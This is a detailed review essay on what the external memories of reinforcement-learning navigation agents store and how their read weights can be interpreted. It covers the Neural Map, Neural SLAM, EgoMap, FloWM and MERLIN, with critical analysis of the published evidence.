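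The winning agent had an LSTM as well as a map. The map had only 9 by 9 cells for the whole maze, so many positions shared one cell. An agent with only the map would face a wall, start to turn, and at the next frame have no record of which way it was turning, so it sometimes got stuck swinging left and right. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov added an LSTM just before the output to keep track of recent actions. They give no results for the map on its own.

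The argument from the tile maze no longer works once the agent has an LSTM, because the agent could store the colour of the torch there instead of in the map. Nothing in the training limits the LSTM to information from recent turns. The map evidently helps, since the agent with both memories does 14 points better than the agent with only the LSTM. But we can't infer from the agent's success that the colour is in the map.

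Parisotto and Salakhutdinov also show an episode of about 110 steps, in which the agent walks down a corridor, sees the wrong tower, and goes back towards the torch until it finds the right tower. They present the episode as showing that the environment requires the agent to store information for a very long time. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the agent saw the torch a second time on the way.

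In the 2018 version, the LSTM has a larger role. It receives the current view, the global read and the previous context read, and its state now supplies the input for the key. A recorded context weight therefore depends on the LSTM's state at that moment. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov also replaced the Doom results with three tasks, in mazes of sizes 4 to 8. On the torch task, the map made almost no difference in the smallest mazes (95.8% against 95.7% for the LSTM) but a clear one in the largest (70.3% against 60.3%). In another task, where the agent scored a point each time it revisited the right goal, the map agent scored 17.4 in the smallest mazes and the LSTM 7.3. In the third task, the agent had to find a goal and return to its starting point. In mazes of size 5, it succeeded in 92.2% of episodes with the map and 71.5% without it.

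These results suggest that the LSTM and the map store different things. The torch's colour is a single yes-or-no fact, which an LSTM can hold for some time. The route back to a place takes more storage, and in the small mazes the map helps most on the tasks that require that route. If so, a researcher studying what the map is for would probably learn more by looking for places in it than for the torch's colour.

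### When the agent has to estimate its own cell

The Neural Map depends on a position signal, which Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2017) object in *Neural SLAM* that real robots can rarely count on. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) is the standard robotics problem of building a map while working out one's position on it. Zhang and colleagues built some of the steps used in SLAM into the way their agent addresses a grid-shaped memory. The agent starts from a known position, and from then on its write weighting serves as its estimate of where it is.

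The weighting begins as a smooth hump around the starting cell. At each step, the system moves the hump according to the last action, which gives a predicted weighting *m*. It also compares a key with every cell, which gives a content weighting *k*. A gate *g* between 0 and 1 combines the two:

*w* = *g k* + (1 − *g*) *m*

The system then blurs the result slightly to allow for errors in movement, and sharpens it again. The agent writes to the position estimated from its own movements when *g* is 0, and to whichever cells resemble what it is looking for when *g* is 1. Training sets *g*, so the map's layout is partly learned, and it can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues state that the position in the memory is the centre of mass of the weights, not the agent's true position in the world. An observer therefore can't assume that something in the north-east cell concerns the north-east corner.

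The agent had to explore a grid world until it had seen every reachable square. In the recordings, the write weights become tightly focused, while the read weights spread out over the map. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a spread-out read helps summarise the map for planning. That may be right, but read weights spread over the whole map leave little to interpret, because they don't show which place the agent is considering.

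In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a second agent with the same memory but without the step that moves the hump, so it had to learn how actions should change the address. Like the full Neural SLAM agent, it developed focused writes and spread-out reads. Yet on 50 test worlds larger than any in training, it finished exploring only 18, while the full agent finished 46 and three LSTM agents with no external memory finished 33, 37 and 37. Since this pattern in the recordings appeared in both the best agent and the worst, it doesn't show that an agent is using its memory well.

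The LSTM baseline also changed between versions here. In an earlier version, Zhang and colleagues tested only one LSTM agent on these worlds, and it finished 5. In the later version, an agent of the same design finished 37, while Neural SLAM stayed at 46. The figures for the memory with no motion step also come from the later version.

### Can anyone say what is in a cell?

In that earlier text, Zhang and colleagues gave the cells of their map a definite meaning. Robots often use an occupancy grid, a map in which each cell holds the probability that something is blocking it. They proposed to treat every stored number as the log odds of occupancy, so that

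*p* = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(*M*(*x*, *y*)))

An empty memory of zeros then gives a probability of one half everywhere, which represents complete uncertainty. However, training rewards the network for exploring, not for storing occupancy, so the cells could hold any other information. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison between the resulting probabilities and the actual walls.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have changed their minds in the later text. They emphasise that they do not require the map to match an occupancy grid, and that the agent has to learn what is useful to write. They still put the stored numbers through the same S-shaped function before drawing them, and average the result over the sixteen numbers in each cell. But they now treat the black and white squares, which they had interpreted as probabilities of a wall, as just a way to make the memory visible.

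Gupta, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, face the same ambiguity. Their simulated robot moves through scans of real buildings. A convolutional network turns each camera image into a top-down estimate *f*′ of the space around the robot, together with a confidence *c*′. The system rotates and shifts the old map to follow the robot's known movement, and then merges the two:

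*f* ← (*f c* + *f*′ *c*′) / (*c* + *c*′), and *c* ← *c* + *c*′

If a cell holds 0.2 with confidence 1 and a new view gives 0.8 with confidence 3, the merged value is 0.65 with confidence 4. A planning network then receives the whole map as input, so there is no read weighting to record. It works out the next move using value iteration, which spreads the value of the goal outwards across the map one cell at a time.

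Gupta and colleagues explain that no one supervises the map *f* during training, and that the network may store whatever helps the planner. They describe *f* as a map of free space "to make description in this section concrete". But Parisotto and Salakhutdinov describe the same system as forcing its map to be a prediction of free space. Since specialists differ about this, a casual reader probably can't tell from the pictures what the map contains.

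Gupta and colleagues tested their mapping network separately on predicting free space, and they report that it works. This shows that the design can hold a map of free space, but not that the navigating robot's map is one, because they trained the robot's network for a different purpose. They also mention that the mapper can fill in areas the robot has not seen, using regularities it has learned from other buildings. Some cells may therefore hold guesses rather than a record of what the robot observed.

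*EgoMap* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a map of objects. It uses the camera's geometry and a depth reading to compute where each part of an image lies in the world, and writes that part's features to the matching map cell. This puts two objects in the same view in different cells, and keeps an object in the same cell when it is seen from another side. Each new look at a cell that already has contents replaces a tenth of them, so the cell holds a running average rather than any particular view. After seven more looks, less than half of the original contents remain.

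The EgoMap agent outperformed the Neural Map and an agent with only a recurrent network in three of four Doom scenarios, and in all four on layouts it had not seen. In the scenario where the agent had to find a red totem and return to a green one, EgoMap scored 0.848 out of 1 on unseen layouts, compared with 0.723 for the Neural Map and 0.633 for the recurrent agent.

Beeching and colleagues call their design highly interpretable, and their pictures are the best of this group. They reduce the sixteen numbers in each cell to three and draw these as colours, beside the weights of the context read. In one episode, the agent must collect six items in order. At step 5, it sees the fourth item, too early to collect it, and a coloured patch appears on the map. About a hundred steps later, it collects the third item, and the weights then move to the patch where it had stored the fourth. At step 140,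 the fourth item is in view again, and the weights no longer single out its cell. What the agent stores, where it stores it and when it reads it all fit the task, so a reader can follow what the agent is doing without a decoder.

In the same paper, Beeching and colleagues tested the agent on the totem scenario with parts of the design removed and found that it did about as well without the context read. On unseen layouts, the full agent scored 0.814 at that stage of training, and the agent without the context read scored 0.811, which is no real difference. Without the global read it scored 0.771, and with no map at all it scored 0.662. Either read alone can therefore provide most of the map's benefit, and the global read, which produces no picture, can provide almost all of it.

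The design could most easily do without the part of the memory that is easiest to interpret, but this doesn't prove that the weights in the pictures are unused. An agent trained without a context read learns to manage without one, while an agent trained with both reads may come to depend on both. Results may also differ in the six-item scenario.

### Measuring what a cell holds

None of these studies trained a decoder on the cells of an agent's map. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), a team of agents builds a common top-down map of a maze, and the paper again shows pictures of the map as it fills in. It also reports artificial neurons that respond to an agent's own location or to another agent's. These neurons are in a narrow layer of the network that uses the map, so they are evidence about that network rather than about the map's cells.

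McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, did put decoders on the cells. They studied FloWM, a system that learns to predict the next frames from a moving camera in a room of sliding blocks. FloWM has no goals, so it is not fully a navigation agent, but its memory is the kind of map discussed here. The map has 33 by 33 cells around the camera, each with 256 learned numbers and no labels. FloWM keeps five copies of the map. One stays still, and the other four each shift one cell per step in a different direction, so that a moving block can keep moving in memory while it is out of sight.

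McMillen and Yilmaz tested whether a block's position is stored in the cell where the layout puts it. They let FloWM watch for 70 steps and then predict 70 more with no new frames. One decoder applied a linear formula to each cell separately, so it could find a block only if that block's own cell encoded its position. The other was a convolutional network that took the whole map as input and had about seven million trained weights, more than half as many as FloWM. Chance performance was below 0.1%.

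Both decoders found about 96% of the blocks inside the camera's field of view. Of the blocks outside it, the large decoder found 89% and the single-cell decoder found 66%. So about two thirds of the unseen blocks can each be read from a single cell of the map. For a further fifth or so, the information is in the map, but extracting it requires neighbouring cells or a more complicated calculation. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the large decoder computes part of the position itself. They add that the large decoder both uses more of the map and is more powerful, so the experiment can't show which of these differences explains its better results.

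McMillen and Yilmaz also found that some of the information in a cell comes from FloWM's own predictions. FloWM receives no images during the second 70 steps, yet the large decoder did 8 points better on blocks that would have been in view than on those that would not. They attribute this to a step in which FloWM generates a predicted frame and writes it back into the map, which makes the cells in view easier to decode.

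The layout also limits what the map can contain. FloWM's designers chose the velocities of the five copies, which determined which moving objects the map could track. When McMillen and Yilmaz let the blocks move diagonally or at double speed, the released model found only about 4% of the blocks that did so when they were out of view. It still found 73% of the blocks that moved in a way the five copies could follow. Retraining on the new motions helped little.

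## What do MERLIN's reads show about places and goals?

Each cell in the Neural Map corresponds to a place, whereas the rows of MERLIN's memory follow the order of the agent's steps. The agent receives its own velocity but no position signal, so no row carries a place label. But the simulator records the agent's position at every step, and Wayne and colleagues used this log to work out where the agent had been when it wrote each row. They then examined where the agent had written the rows it read on its way to a goal.

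They did this in the largest of their navigation tasks, a building with up to seven rooms and random corridors on a floor 15 units square. One room contains a goal worth 10 points. Each time the agent reaches the goal, the simulator moves the agent to a random room, and it has to find the same goal again. It has 90 seconds to do this as often as it can. MERLIN averaged 24 visits, compared with 19 for professional game testers and 11 for an LSTM agent. MERLIN was the only agent tested that got faster on later returns.

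### From a camera image to a row

MERLIN consists of a memory-based predictor and a policy. Each has its own LSTM, and both read from the same memory. A single step goes as follows:

1. The predictor has already made a guess about the coming moment, called the prior, from its LSTM state and its latest reads. The guess gives a mean and a spread for each of 200 numbers.
2. An encoder compresses the new observation, which includes a camera image of 12,288 numbers, the agent's velocity, its last action and its last reward.
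3. Another network uses the encoded observation to correct the guess. The system draws 200 numbers from the corrected distribution, and these are the state variable, *z*.
4. The policy receives *z*, reads from the memory with its single head, and chooses an action.
5. The predictor's LSTM receives *z*, the action and its own previous reads. It sends out three keys, one for each of its heads, and gets back three new reads.
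6. The system writes *z* to the next row.

Training requires the predictor to rebuild the image, velocity, action and reward from *z*, and to predict the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Training also penalises the gap between the prior and the corrected distribution, so the predictor learns to predict the next state variable as well as summarise the present.

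Only the policy learns by trial and error, and Wayne and colleagues blocked its error signals from reaching the predictor. Error signals also travel back through only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, while the agent may need something it saw a minute ago. Training therefore shapes each row to describe and predict the moment it was written, not to be useful when the agent reads it later.

The content of the rows seems to matter more than how the agent stores them. Wayne and colleagues also trained an agent that wrote one vector per step, as MERLIN does, but learned what to write from reward alone. In the large building, this agent averaged 11 visits, no better than the agent with only an LSTM. The two memory agents also differ in other ways; for example, the comparison agent has no separate predictor.

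MERLIN's rows are easier to read than the cells of a Neural Map because the agent already includes a network that turns *z* back into an image. Wayne and colleagues used this network to draw the predictor's forecast of the next image. The drawings were good when the return had little weight in training and worse when it had a lot, and the agent with the best drawings was not the best navigator. The researchers also found that the return prediction was most sensitive to the pixels showing the goal object, but only if errors in predicting the return could change the state variable during training. A row may therefore describe the goal more accurately than it describes the wallpaper.

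The paper's drawings show expected and current views, not the rows that the heads selected. So its findings about navigation reads are about where the agent was when it wrote a row, and only indirectly about what the row contains.

### What the memory adds to a row later

A row has 400 numbers. The first 200 are the state variable from the moment of writing. The other 200 start at zero, and over the following steps the memory system adds a fading sum of later state variables to them. Wayne and colleagues call this retroactive memory updating. In their step-by-step form of the rule, the second half of row *t* becomes

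Σₖ (1 − γ) γᵏ⁻¹ *z*ₜ₊ₖ, for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

With γ at 0.96, the next state variable has a weight of 0.04, the one after that 0.0384, and so on. Half of the total weight comes from the first 17 steps, just over a second, and 87% from the first 50. If the agent walks through a doorway and sees the goal two seconds later, the row for the doorway also contains a faint trace of the goal.

A row's contents continue to change after the write, so a researcher has to save them at the moment of the read. The keys have 400 numbers and cover both halves of the row, so a head may select the doorway's row because of how the doorway looked or because of what came after it. Cosine similarity adds up contributions from each number, so a researcher could calculate how much of a match came from each half, but Wayne and colleagues do not report this for the navigation reads.

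The sum can also mix unrelated places. As published, the rule does not reset when the simulator moves the agent to another room. For a row written one second before the agent reaches the goal, about 46% of the weight in the second half comes from the rest of the approach and 54% from wherever the agent went next.

When Wayne and colleagues removed this part of MERLIN's design, the agent took longer to learn and its final performance fell modestly. Removing any of the other parts they tested did more harm.

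### When a row number stops being a date

The simulator runs at 60 frames a second, and the agent receives every fourth frame, or 15 steps a second. A 90-second episode therefore has 90 × 15 = 1,350 steps. The memory also has 1,350 rows, so the last step fills the last row. Row 300 always holds what the agent stored 20 seconds into the episode, and the simulator's log records where the agent was at that moment.

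The designers set both the order of the writes and the fading pattern of the retroactive additions, so neither reveals anything the agent learned. Because the order is fixed, a researcher can date every row without a decoder.

This stops working in the longest task, where the agent must remember hidden platforms in three differently coloured water mazes. The task lasts six minutes, or 5,400 steps, which is four times the number of rows. The memory is full after the first 90 seconds, and each new write then goes to the row that the heads have read least. Row 300 might still hold step 300, or a step from several minutes later. By the end, at least three quarters of the state variables written to the first halves of the rows have been overwritten.

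A researcher can restore the dates by recording which row the system overwrites at each step. This record would also be more informative than the diagonal, because the agent learned how to read, and its reads determine which rows survive. However, the overwriting rule counts all the reading a row has received without adjusting for its age, so an old row may outlast a new one simply because it has had more time to be read.

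Both of the place analyses below use the 90-second task, where row numbers still work as dates.

### Three read heads on the way to the goal

Wayne and colleagues recorded five trained agents in the same 200 mazes. For each of the predictor's three heads, they took the read weighting *w* at every step and calculated its centre of mass:

centre = Σᵢ *w*(*i*) *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the agent's position when it wrote row *i*. They then measured the straight-line distance from this centre to the goal over the last 50 steps of each return. If a head puts 80% of its weight on rows written beside the goal and 20% on rows written 10 units away in one direction, the centre is 2 units from the goal.

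One head read from positions near the agent, and the centre of those positions moved towards the goal as the agent did. A second head read from around the goal while the agent was still far away. The remaining head read from somewhere in between. The heads specialised in this way in all five agents.

The paper's main text and methods section describe the heads slightly differently. According to the main text, one head reads from places just ahead of the agent and another alternates between important stopping points, especially doorways near the goal's room. According to the methods section, which does not mention doorways, one head reads around the agent's current position and the other two read from places closer to the goal. The methods section also states that one head always read from positions slightly closer to the goal than the agent was, which fits either "around" or "just ahead".

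The sample is large but selective. Wayne and colleagues left out the first 100 steps of each episode, so that the agent would already have found the goal, and used only returns that took at least 50 steps. This left at least 1,200 returns per agent. An agent that makes 24 visits in each of 200 mazes makes 4,800 visits, so 1,200 would be about a quarter of them. At that rate a visit takes 56 steps on average, so the 50-step minimum must exclude many ordinary short returns. We therefore know how the heads behave on longer trips, but not whether they specialize in the same way when the agent starts close to the goal.

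The order of the heads is also weaker evidence of specialisation than it may seem. Training starts from random values, so head 2 in one agent does not correspond to head 2 in another. To compare agents, Wayne and colleagues relabelled each agent's heads by how far from the goal they read. Any three heads sorted this way will come out as far, middle and near. The evidence for specialisation is the size of the gaps between these distances. It is also that one head keeps reading near the agent while another keeps reading near the goal.

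### What an average position can hide

Different reads can have the same centre of mass because it is an average. Suppose the agent is 10 units from the goal and a head divides its weight equally between rows from the agent's position and rows from the goal. The centre is then 5 units from the goal, even if the agent has never been to that point.

This matters most for the middle head, because the distance plot is consistent with several explanations of what it reads. The head might select doorways, as the main text describes. It might instead mix near and far places, or spread its weight over everything the agent has seen, since the centre of the explored area is often somewhere between the agent and the goal.

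The claim about doorways is instead based on pictures of example reads, which do show the weight on particular places. The claim would be stronger if one measured how much of the head's weight falls on rows written near a doorway and compared this with the share of all rows written there. The comparison is necessary because the agent passes through doorways on almost every trip, so even a head that picked rows at random would often pick ones written near a doorway.

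The head near the agent has a similar problem. If it puts 95% of its weight on the agent's own position and 5% on rows beside a goal 10 units away, its centre is half a unit closer to the goal than the agent is, which would look like reading "just ahead". Some stray weight is likely, because softmax never gives a row a weight of exactly zero and every successful trip leaves more rows near the goal. Here too, the example pictures support the main text by showing a head reading from places in front of the agent.

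The result for the goal head is harder to explain in another way. Weight on rows written far from the goal would pull the head's centre towards the rest of the building. Because the goal is in a different room each time, the centre can stay close to it only if most of the weight on written rows falls on rows written near the goal.

The analysis also ignores rows that the agent has not written yet, because they have no position. These blank rows can still receive weight. Thirty seconds into an episode, 450 rows are written and 900 are blank. If the key strength is 1, and the key has a similarity of 0.5 to every written row and 0 to every blank row, the blank rows receive 55% of the weight. The centre of mass would be the same if they received none, so it shows where a head was reading from but not how much of its weight went to written rows.

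### Planning a route or predicting the next moment

Wayne and colleagues take the three heads as evidence of "hierarchical goal-directed behaviour", meaning that the agent pursues a nearby aim, such as reaching a doorway, for the sake of a more distant one. Ramani repeats this interpretation. It is a claim about how the agent chooses its actions, but the recorded heads belong to the predictor. The policy, which chooses the actions, has a separate head.

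The predictor's reads can still influence the agent's movements because they help form the next state variable, which goes to the policy. But the predictor's read heads are trained through the task of predicting observations and returns, not by the policy's errors. That task could produce much of the observed pattern without any planning.

Retrieving what the agent saw the last time it was a little further along helps to predict the next image. Predicting the return requires information about how soon the agent will reach the goal. With rewards shrinking by 4% per step, a goal worth 10 points contributes 3.6 points to the return from 25 steps away, 1.3 from 50 steps and less than 0.2 from 100. The 50 steps that Wayne and colleagues analysed are therefore the period in which the goal matters most to the return. They found that the predicted return rose before the goal came into view, and was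 more accurate than the comparison agents' predictions as the agent approached the goal. A head that retrieves memories of the goal would help predict the return even if the policy reached the goal without it.

If the count confirmed the doorway reads, the same explanation could apply to them. The view changes abruptly when the agent passes through a door, so memories from doorways may be especially useful for prediction.

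These results don't rule out planning in MERLIN. Recording the policy's own head on the same returns would be a good first test, but the published navigation analysis does not include it. Wayne and colleagues also built a version in which the policy has no head of its own and receives the predictor's reads directly, and it performed about as well. If the heads in that version specialised in the same way, we would learn more about how the agent steers, but the paper reports only the version's performance.

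Changing the rows would be a more direct test. *Attention or memory?* (2020) describes such an experiment on a different agent, which looks back over a window of recent observations in a T-shaped maze. A past reward indicates whether it should turn left or right. The researchers kept the observation of the reward but replaced all the others with random ones, and the trained agent could no longer solve the task. It evidently needed more than the one observation a person would have considered relevant, although the random replacements may also have disrupted its behavior. The equivalent test for MERLIN would be to replace the rows from doorways and check whether the agent still reached the goal as quickly.

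### Where the agent stands when it reads a row

The analysis of the three heads starts from a moment and traces where the rows being read came from. Wayne and colleagues also started from a row and looked at where the agent was when it read that row. They call the result the row's spatial receptive field, after the term for the region of space in which a neuron responds.

The researchers divided the floor of the large building into a 50 by 50 grid of squares. For each memory row and each square, they averaged the row's read weight over the times the agent was in that square. The weights came from one of the predictor's keys, which they call the third, and the rows were those written after the agent first reached the goal. The published maps show only the most active rows and, for each, the most active 10% of squares. The agent read most of these rows most strongly close to where it had first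 written them.

The maps come from a single episode, which has only 1,350 steps to cover 2,500 squares. Many squares must therefore have one visit or none, so some of the averages are based on a single number. The selection also leaves out the rows that the agent hardly read and the weaker reads elsewhere on the floor. The maps show that some rows were strongly connected with a place in this episode, but not what proportion of the rows were.

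Even that connection could arise without any memory for places. A head that always read the rows from the last two seconds would produce similar maps, because the agent is still near a place two seconds after leaving it. The teleports can test this. Just after the simulator moves the agent to another room, its most recent rows come from somewhere else, so a head that reads older rows written in the new room cannot simply be reading the latest ones. Wayne and colleagues do not separate these two explanations. Matching similar-looking views would also tie rows to places.

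It is also unclear which head the maps describe, because the paper does not explain how the "third key" relates to the head numbers in the distance plot. In that plot, head 3 reads closest to the goal. If the third key belongs to head 3, the maps are puzzling, because a head that retrieves goal memories from far away should read the goal's rows from all over the building. If "third" refers only to the order of the keys inside the network, the key could belong to the head that reads near the agent, and the maps would then largely repeat the distance plot.

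### Attempts to rebuild MERLIN

Nobody appears to have repeated either analysis. A public version of the agent, Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.algorithms.merlin_algorithm* (2019), has the same 1,350 rows, three predictor heads and one policy head. It leaves out the retroactive update, so its keys can only match what the agent encoded at the moment of writing. That would make it a useful comparison for the three heads, but the code comes with no analysis of reads. There is also a smaller version, *MERLIN*, which its author describes as "Currently not working well".

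Other researchers have used MERLIN mainly as a baseline. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer agent that did better than MERLIN on a suite of 30 tasks. They obtained MERLIN's results privately from its developers and did not examine its memory. They warn that the learning curves are not directly comparable, because MERLIN used a different algorithm and trained for 100 billion steps, while their agent trained for 10 billion.

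The closest follow-up, from some of MERLIN's developers, is *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018). It describes a simpler agent that still writes step *t* to row *t* but has three read heads and no retroactive half. Each head gives zero weight to all but a limited number of best-matching rows, which removes most of the stray weight that can shift a centre of mass. The reads go directly to the policy, so they are closer to the agent's decisions than the reads of MERLIN's predictor.

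In one task used by Hung and colleagues, the agent explores two rooms where it can find a coloured square, collects apples elsewhere for 30 seconds, and then has to choose the square of the same colour from several. They drew the agent's path through the two rooms and coloured each step by how much weight a read in the final stage gave it. The weight was greatest on the steps when the agent had been facing the square. Like the MERLIN analysis, this maps memory rows to places, but it also shows which way the agent was looking, which MERLIN's centres of mass leave out. It does not show whether the agent's three heads had divided the work as MERLIN's did.

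## Do these agents keep a record of particular events?

An episodic record is stored information about a particular past event. A memory counts as one only if it keeps the event separate from other events, the agent retrieves it when it becomes relevant, and an observer can tell when the event happened. MERLIN writes to its memory in a fixed order, which separates and dates events at least until the memory is full, but the agent has to learn to retrieve them. Wayne and colleagues examined retrieval in tasks where the agent needs one particular moment from its past, such as the turn on which it saw a certain card.

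### The matching card

The simplest of these tasks is the children's game of pairs. Eight pairs of cards, each showing a handwritten character, lie face down on a four-by-four grid. The agent turns over one card per step and scores a point when two cards in a row match. It has 24 turns, the most that a perfect player would need. The simulator slightly rotates, shifts and enlarges the picture each time, so the agent can't rely on finding an identical image in memory.

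The memory has 40 rows for this game, which is more than the number of turns, and Wayne and colleagues switched off the retroactive updates. Each row therefore describes one look at one card. The state variable also encodes the agent's last action, which here is its choice of square, so a row can hold both a picture and its position. The agent needs the picture to find the right row and the position to know which card to turn over next.

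Wayne and colleagues show the reads from one game. On step 5, the agent turned over a card whose twin it had already seen, and its read focused on the row from when it saw the twin. On step 6, it turned over the twin and scored.

The researchers do not report how often the strongest read fell on the twin's row, although they could have counted this because the simulator contains every twin's location. MERLIN learned to play optimally, so it must regularly use information about earlier cards, but it could hold some of that information in its LSTM states. An agent with only an LSTM failed to learn the game, which makes it less likely that MERLIN relied on its LSTMs alone.

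### What an object turned out to be worth

In another task, the agent has 90 seconds in an open arena with eight different objects. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly assigns each object a value of +2 or −1, with at least two of each, so the agent can learn an object's value only by collecting it. Once the agent has collected all the good objects, the same eight reappear in new positions.

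In 50 episodes, Wayne and colleagues looked at the moments when MERLIN was three steps from collecting an object. They found the memory row with the largest weight from any read head, then checked what the agent had collected in the 15 steps after it wrote that row. It had more often collected the object it was now approaching than a different one. They take this to suggest that MERLIN recognises an object from different angles and against different backgrounds.

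However, the method can count a case as "same object" even if the agent retrieved nothing from its earlier experience with the object. This happens when the strongest read falls on a row from the last 12 steps, because the 15 steps after that row include the upcoming collection. Wayne and colleagues do not mention excluding recent rows. In the navigation task, one of MERLIN's heads read mostly from rows written near the agent, so such cases could be common here too.

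Their second analysis avoids this problem because it applies a decoder to the rows and ignores the read weights. After MERLIN had collected an object twice, they took the row written three steps before the first collection. They trained logistic regressions on 25,000 such rows to predict whether the object was good or bad. The decoder was right 63% of the time when it used the original half of the row, which describes the moment of writing, and 93% of the time when it used the retroactive half, which summarizes later moments.

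A decoder can beat 50% here without using the row, because a skilled agent collects more good objects than bad ones. If 63 out of every 100 objects in the sample were good, always answering "good" would score 63%. Wayne and colleagues attribute the 63% to this imbalance, which makes sense, since the agent had not yet tried the object when it wrote the original half. They do not report the share of good objects, but it was probably not much above 63%, or the decoder could have scored higher by always answering "good". The retroactive half therefore adds about 30 percentage points over guessing.

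The agent first observes the reward one step after collecting the object, and the state variable from that step makes up only about 3.5% of the retroactive sum. Later state variables may repeat the information, which would make it easier to decode. Either way, the row connects what the object looked like with what happened when the agent collected it. This connection comes from the designers' fixed rule rather than from learning, although the agent did learn to encode rewards in a form that can still be decoded after the summing.

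There is some evidence that MERLIN uses this kind of information as well as storing it, because its return predictions became more accurate once it had collected an object of the same type. However, that information could have come from its LSTM state rather than its external memory.

### An object seen before it mattered

The hardest test of retrieval is about latent learning, the psychologists' term for learning something before there is any reward for it. The agent starts in a T-shaped maze with a random object in a room at the end of each arm. It can't collect the objects and gets no reward for looking at them. After picking up four apples, it moves to a long corridor and collects more. The simulator then returns it to the maze, where the doors to both rooms are now closed and a glass case displays one of the two objects. The agent can open only one door. It earns 10 points for the object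 shown in the case and loses 3 for the other.

MERLIN learned to choose the right door, while the agents trained from reward alone chose at random. When MERLIN faced the glass case, its policy read most strongly from a memory row written in the first phase, as the agent approached the same object. This read is more closely tied to the agent's decision than the predictor's reads in the navigation analysis were. Wayne and colleagues present it as an example and do not report how often such reads occurred.

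They also trained decoders to predict the correct arm from the predictor's reads, starting when the agent returned to the maze. Accuracy was nearly perfect. But they had removed the episodes in which the agent did not reach the goal, so in every remaining episode the agent went on to choose the arm with the object. The decoders could therefore have succeeded by detecting the agent's choice rather than a memory of where the object was. Testing them on the removed episodes in which the agent chose the wrong arm would distinguish these two explanations.

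Even with that reservation, the T-maze is MERLIN's best example of an episodic record. The agent stored the sight of the object before anything indicated that it was important, and retrieved it when the glass case made it relevant.

MERLIN handles some events differently. In another task, a written instruction naming an object and a room appeared only for the first five steps. Decoders given both the predictor's LSTM state and its memory reads could recover the instruction at any later point in the episode. Wayne and colleagues describe this as persistent activity. Because the information is available at every step, the result does not identify a moment when the agent looked up the instruction.

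### Reading from a store of recent frames

*Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler memory than MERLIN's. It automatically holds the agent's most recent frames. A convolutional network encodes each frame separately, and the memory keeps two transformed copies of each encoding, one to match against a key and one to return when the agent reads the row. The read is content-based, with softmax weights.

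The agents differ in how they build the key. In the simplest agent, the key depends only on the current frame. Another agent uses an LSTM to produce the key, and a third also feeds what it has just read from memory into its LSTM, so that one read can influence the next.

One of the tasks resembles the tile maze. A yellow or green block at the start of a corridor determines whether the agent should go to a red or a blue block at the far end. Oh and colleagues trained their agents on corridors of 5, 7 and 9 blocks with a store of 11 past frames. They then tested them on longer corridors with a store of 49. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the correct goal:

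| Corridor length | LSTM without a frame store | Frame store without an LSTM | Frame store with LSTM and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 blocks | 98.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 blocks | 63.6% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| 30 blocks | 60.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 40 blocks | 59.2% | 77.2% | 89.0% |

The results at 40 blocks may reflect the size of the store. The walk takes at least about 40 steps, plus any turns, so the frame with the coloured block may have dropped out of the store before the agent had to choose.

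The agent without an LSTM provides especially clear evidence of what it read, because it can use only the current frame and the stored ones. The network encodes each frame separately, so the colour can't spread into rows written later, as it could in the Neural Map. An agent that chooses correctly 98% of the time after 30 blocks must therefore be reading frames that show the coloured block, unless it encoded the colour in its behaviour, for instance by walking down the corridor differently. An agent that received only its last 12 frames could have done the same, but it did no better than chance in corridors of 15 blocks or more.

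The recordings also show when the agent read these frames. In a long corridor, the agent with feedback put little weight on the frame with the coloured block until it reached the far end, and then focused sharply on that frame. Oh and colleagues report that the other two agents focused less sharply, and they link this to more wrong choices in long corridors. Their results support this only in part, because the agent without an LSTM did as well as the one with feedback in corridors of up to 35 blocks. A less focused read seems to have been good enough for most corridors.

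A second task required the agent to compare two events. It saw two small rooms with coloured patterns, and had to go to the blue block if the patterns were the same and to the red block if they differed. The agent without an LSTM gave weight to both rooms before choosing. It was right 99% of the time on the patterns it had trained on, but only 69% of the time on new ones. The agent with feedback read mostly from one room at first and gradually shifted to the other as it approached the goals. It was right 100% of the time on the training patterns and 92% of the time on new ones.

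Both agents retrieved the relevant frames, so their read weights would make either look competent. Oh and colleagues think a single read returns a blend of the two patterns, which makes them hard to compare. They believe the agent without an LSTM had memorised the blends from its training rooms, while the agent with feedback could compare the patterns over several steps. They base this account of the comparison on an example trajectory and the test scores, so it remains a hypothesis.

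### Using reads to assign credit

Hung and colleagues mapped the reads of their Reconstructive Memory Agent, a simplified relative of MERLIN, onto the agent's path through two rooms. In an easier version of that task, the agent faces the coloured square for the first 5 seconds instead of having to search for it. It then collects apples for 30 seconds, as before, and the choice begins at step 526. In the published recording, one read at that step puts its weight on the first few steps of the episode, when the square was in view. The agent learned the task about equally well with delays from 0 to 60 seconds.

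Hung and colleagues then used such reads in training. When the agent has to search for the square, the reward for finding it comes more than 30 seconds later, and the apples collected in between make it hard for training to connect the two. Their method, Temporal Value Transport, looks for reads whose key strength rises above a threshold. It then adds a bonus to the reward of each earlier step *t*:

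*r*ₜ ← *r*ₜ + α *w*[*t*] *V*

Here *w*[*t*] is the weight the read gave row *t*, *V* is the return the agent predicts just after the read, and α is a constant, such as 0.9. If the agent predicts 8 points and a row receives a quarter of the weight, the step that wrote the row gains 0.9 × 0.25 × 8 = 1.8 points. The method skips the most recent steps, which ordinary training can already reach.

With this method, the agent learned to seek out the coloured square and face it. The same agent without it wandered at random in the first phase and did only slightly better than chance at the end. We learn more about the reads from this result than from a plot, because the method depends on them. If strong reads had mostly pointed to irrelevant moments, training would have rewarded irrelevant actions. But the reads do not have to be exact, since a bonus for neighbouring steps would also encourage the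 agent to find the square.

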